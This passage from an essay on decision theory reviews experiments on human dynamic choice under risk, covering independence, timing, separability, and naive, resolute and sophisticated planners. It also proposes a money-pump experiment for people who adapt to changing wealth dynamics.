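Suppose a worker must rent a flat before she learns whether her income will be high or low. A cheap flat gives her a utility of 6 either way, and an expensive one gives her 10 with a high income and 0 with a low one. If she is certain of a high income, she rents the expensive flat and gets 10. If she is certain of a low income, or has an even chance of either, she rents the cheap flat and gets 6. She therefore prefers a high income to a low one, but is indifferent between them once each is mixed equally with a low income. A researcher who recorded only her income would report a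 violation of independence, even though she maximises expected utility over outcomes that include the flat. The researcher would find no violation if the worker learned her income before choosing a flat.

The objections do not refute the main behavioural finding that, in both experiments that estimated η, people took less risk relative to their current wealth when gains compounded. No single power or logarithmic function applied to each choice separately fits that change. The results are consistent with the growth criterion, but they do not identify the preferences behind the change or show that those preferences violate independence.

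### Choices inside decision trees

Experiments with decision trees come closer to testing whether people keep to their plans. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) studied the pattern shown by the woman who likes certainty, which is to switch to the riskier prize when the chances of both prizes fall in the same proportion. They paid real money and tested four principles that together would rule this pattern out. The one that failed was timing independence, which requires a person to make the same choice whether she commits before chance moves or decides afterwards.

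The later experiment in *Are Bygones Bygones?* focused on separability. Everyone who reached the choice could take £8 or an 80 per cent chance of £14. One group chose immediately. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares, six of which ended the task with nothing. A third had to pick six of eight squares without hitting the single losing one. Each participant in the last two groups had a 25 per cent chance of reaching the choice.

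Seen from the start, the options for these two groups are a 25 per cent chance of £8 and a 20 per cent chance of £14. On Machina's view, a person who prefers the second should still take the gamble after surviving the squares, even if she would have taken the certain £8 without facing the earlier risk. Research on mood suggests instead that people who have just been lucky become more cautious. Cubitt and colleagues found no evidence that the earlier risks affected the choice in either direction. Together with the 1998 result, this suggests that people who violate independence tend to change their minds once the earlier risk is resolved, instead of continuing to take into account the risks they have escaped. If so, most of them do not already have the preferences that Machina's defence requires.

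Studies that classify people as naive, resolute or sophisticated disagree about which type is most common. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used both people's decisions and the values they placed on decision problems. Most participants were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. In Hey and Panaccione (2011), *Dynamic decision making*, people divided a sum of money twice, with a chance event in between. A majority were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated and few were naive. Georgalos (2016) studied investment choices with unknown probabilities and found that most participants sensitive to this ambiguity were sophisticated, while few were resolute.

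These differences may come from the tasks as much as from the people. Someone may keep to a plan for dividing money but abandon a plan to gamble. The classification also depends on which types a study allows; *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, by Caferra, Hey and colleagues, lists expected-utility maximisers separately from resolute people. The evidence does not support assuming that people are generally resolute, or that they generally foresee their own changes of mind.

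*When Allais meets Ulysses* tests the same participants for independence, dynamic consistency, separability and whether they treat a two-stage lottery like the equivalent one-stage lottery. It finds that the size of the probabilities strongly affects whether they do. A researcher who assumes that people treat the two lotteries alike may therefore mistake a reaction to the number of stages for a violation of independence.

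### A money pump with changing dynamics

None of these experiments offered a money pump to people who had adapted to wealth dynamics. Deng, Kellen and Hotaling (2026) note in *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* that most research on risky choice still uses single decisions. Participants in the Copenhagen experiment and its 2026 successor made long series of choices, but they faced the two dynamics in separate sessions and started each session with a fresh sum. Nobody held a bet while the dynamics changed, which is when an agent whose evaluation function follows the current dynamics becomes exploitable.

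An experiment could put the trader's offers to real people. Participants would learn in advance that gains will start to compound before the coin toss and that several more rounds will follow. To identify naive participants, the experimenter would offer to sell one group the bet of +$50 or −$40 and later offer to cancel it for a fee. To identify sophisticated ones, the experimenter would give a second group the bet at the start and let them pay to prevent a later offer to take it back.

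The same people would also need to complete separate additive and compounding sessions, so that the experimenter could estimate η in each. If their η rose from about 0 in the additive session to about 1 in the compounding session and they paid, the change in their evaluation function would have cost them money. If η rose but they refused to pay because they saw that their wealth would later compound, a single utility function for final wealth would explain their refusal better than a function that depends on the current dynamics.
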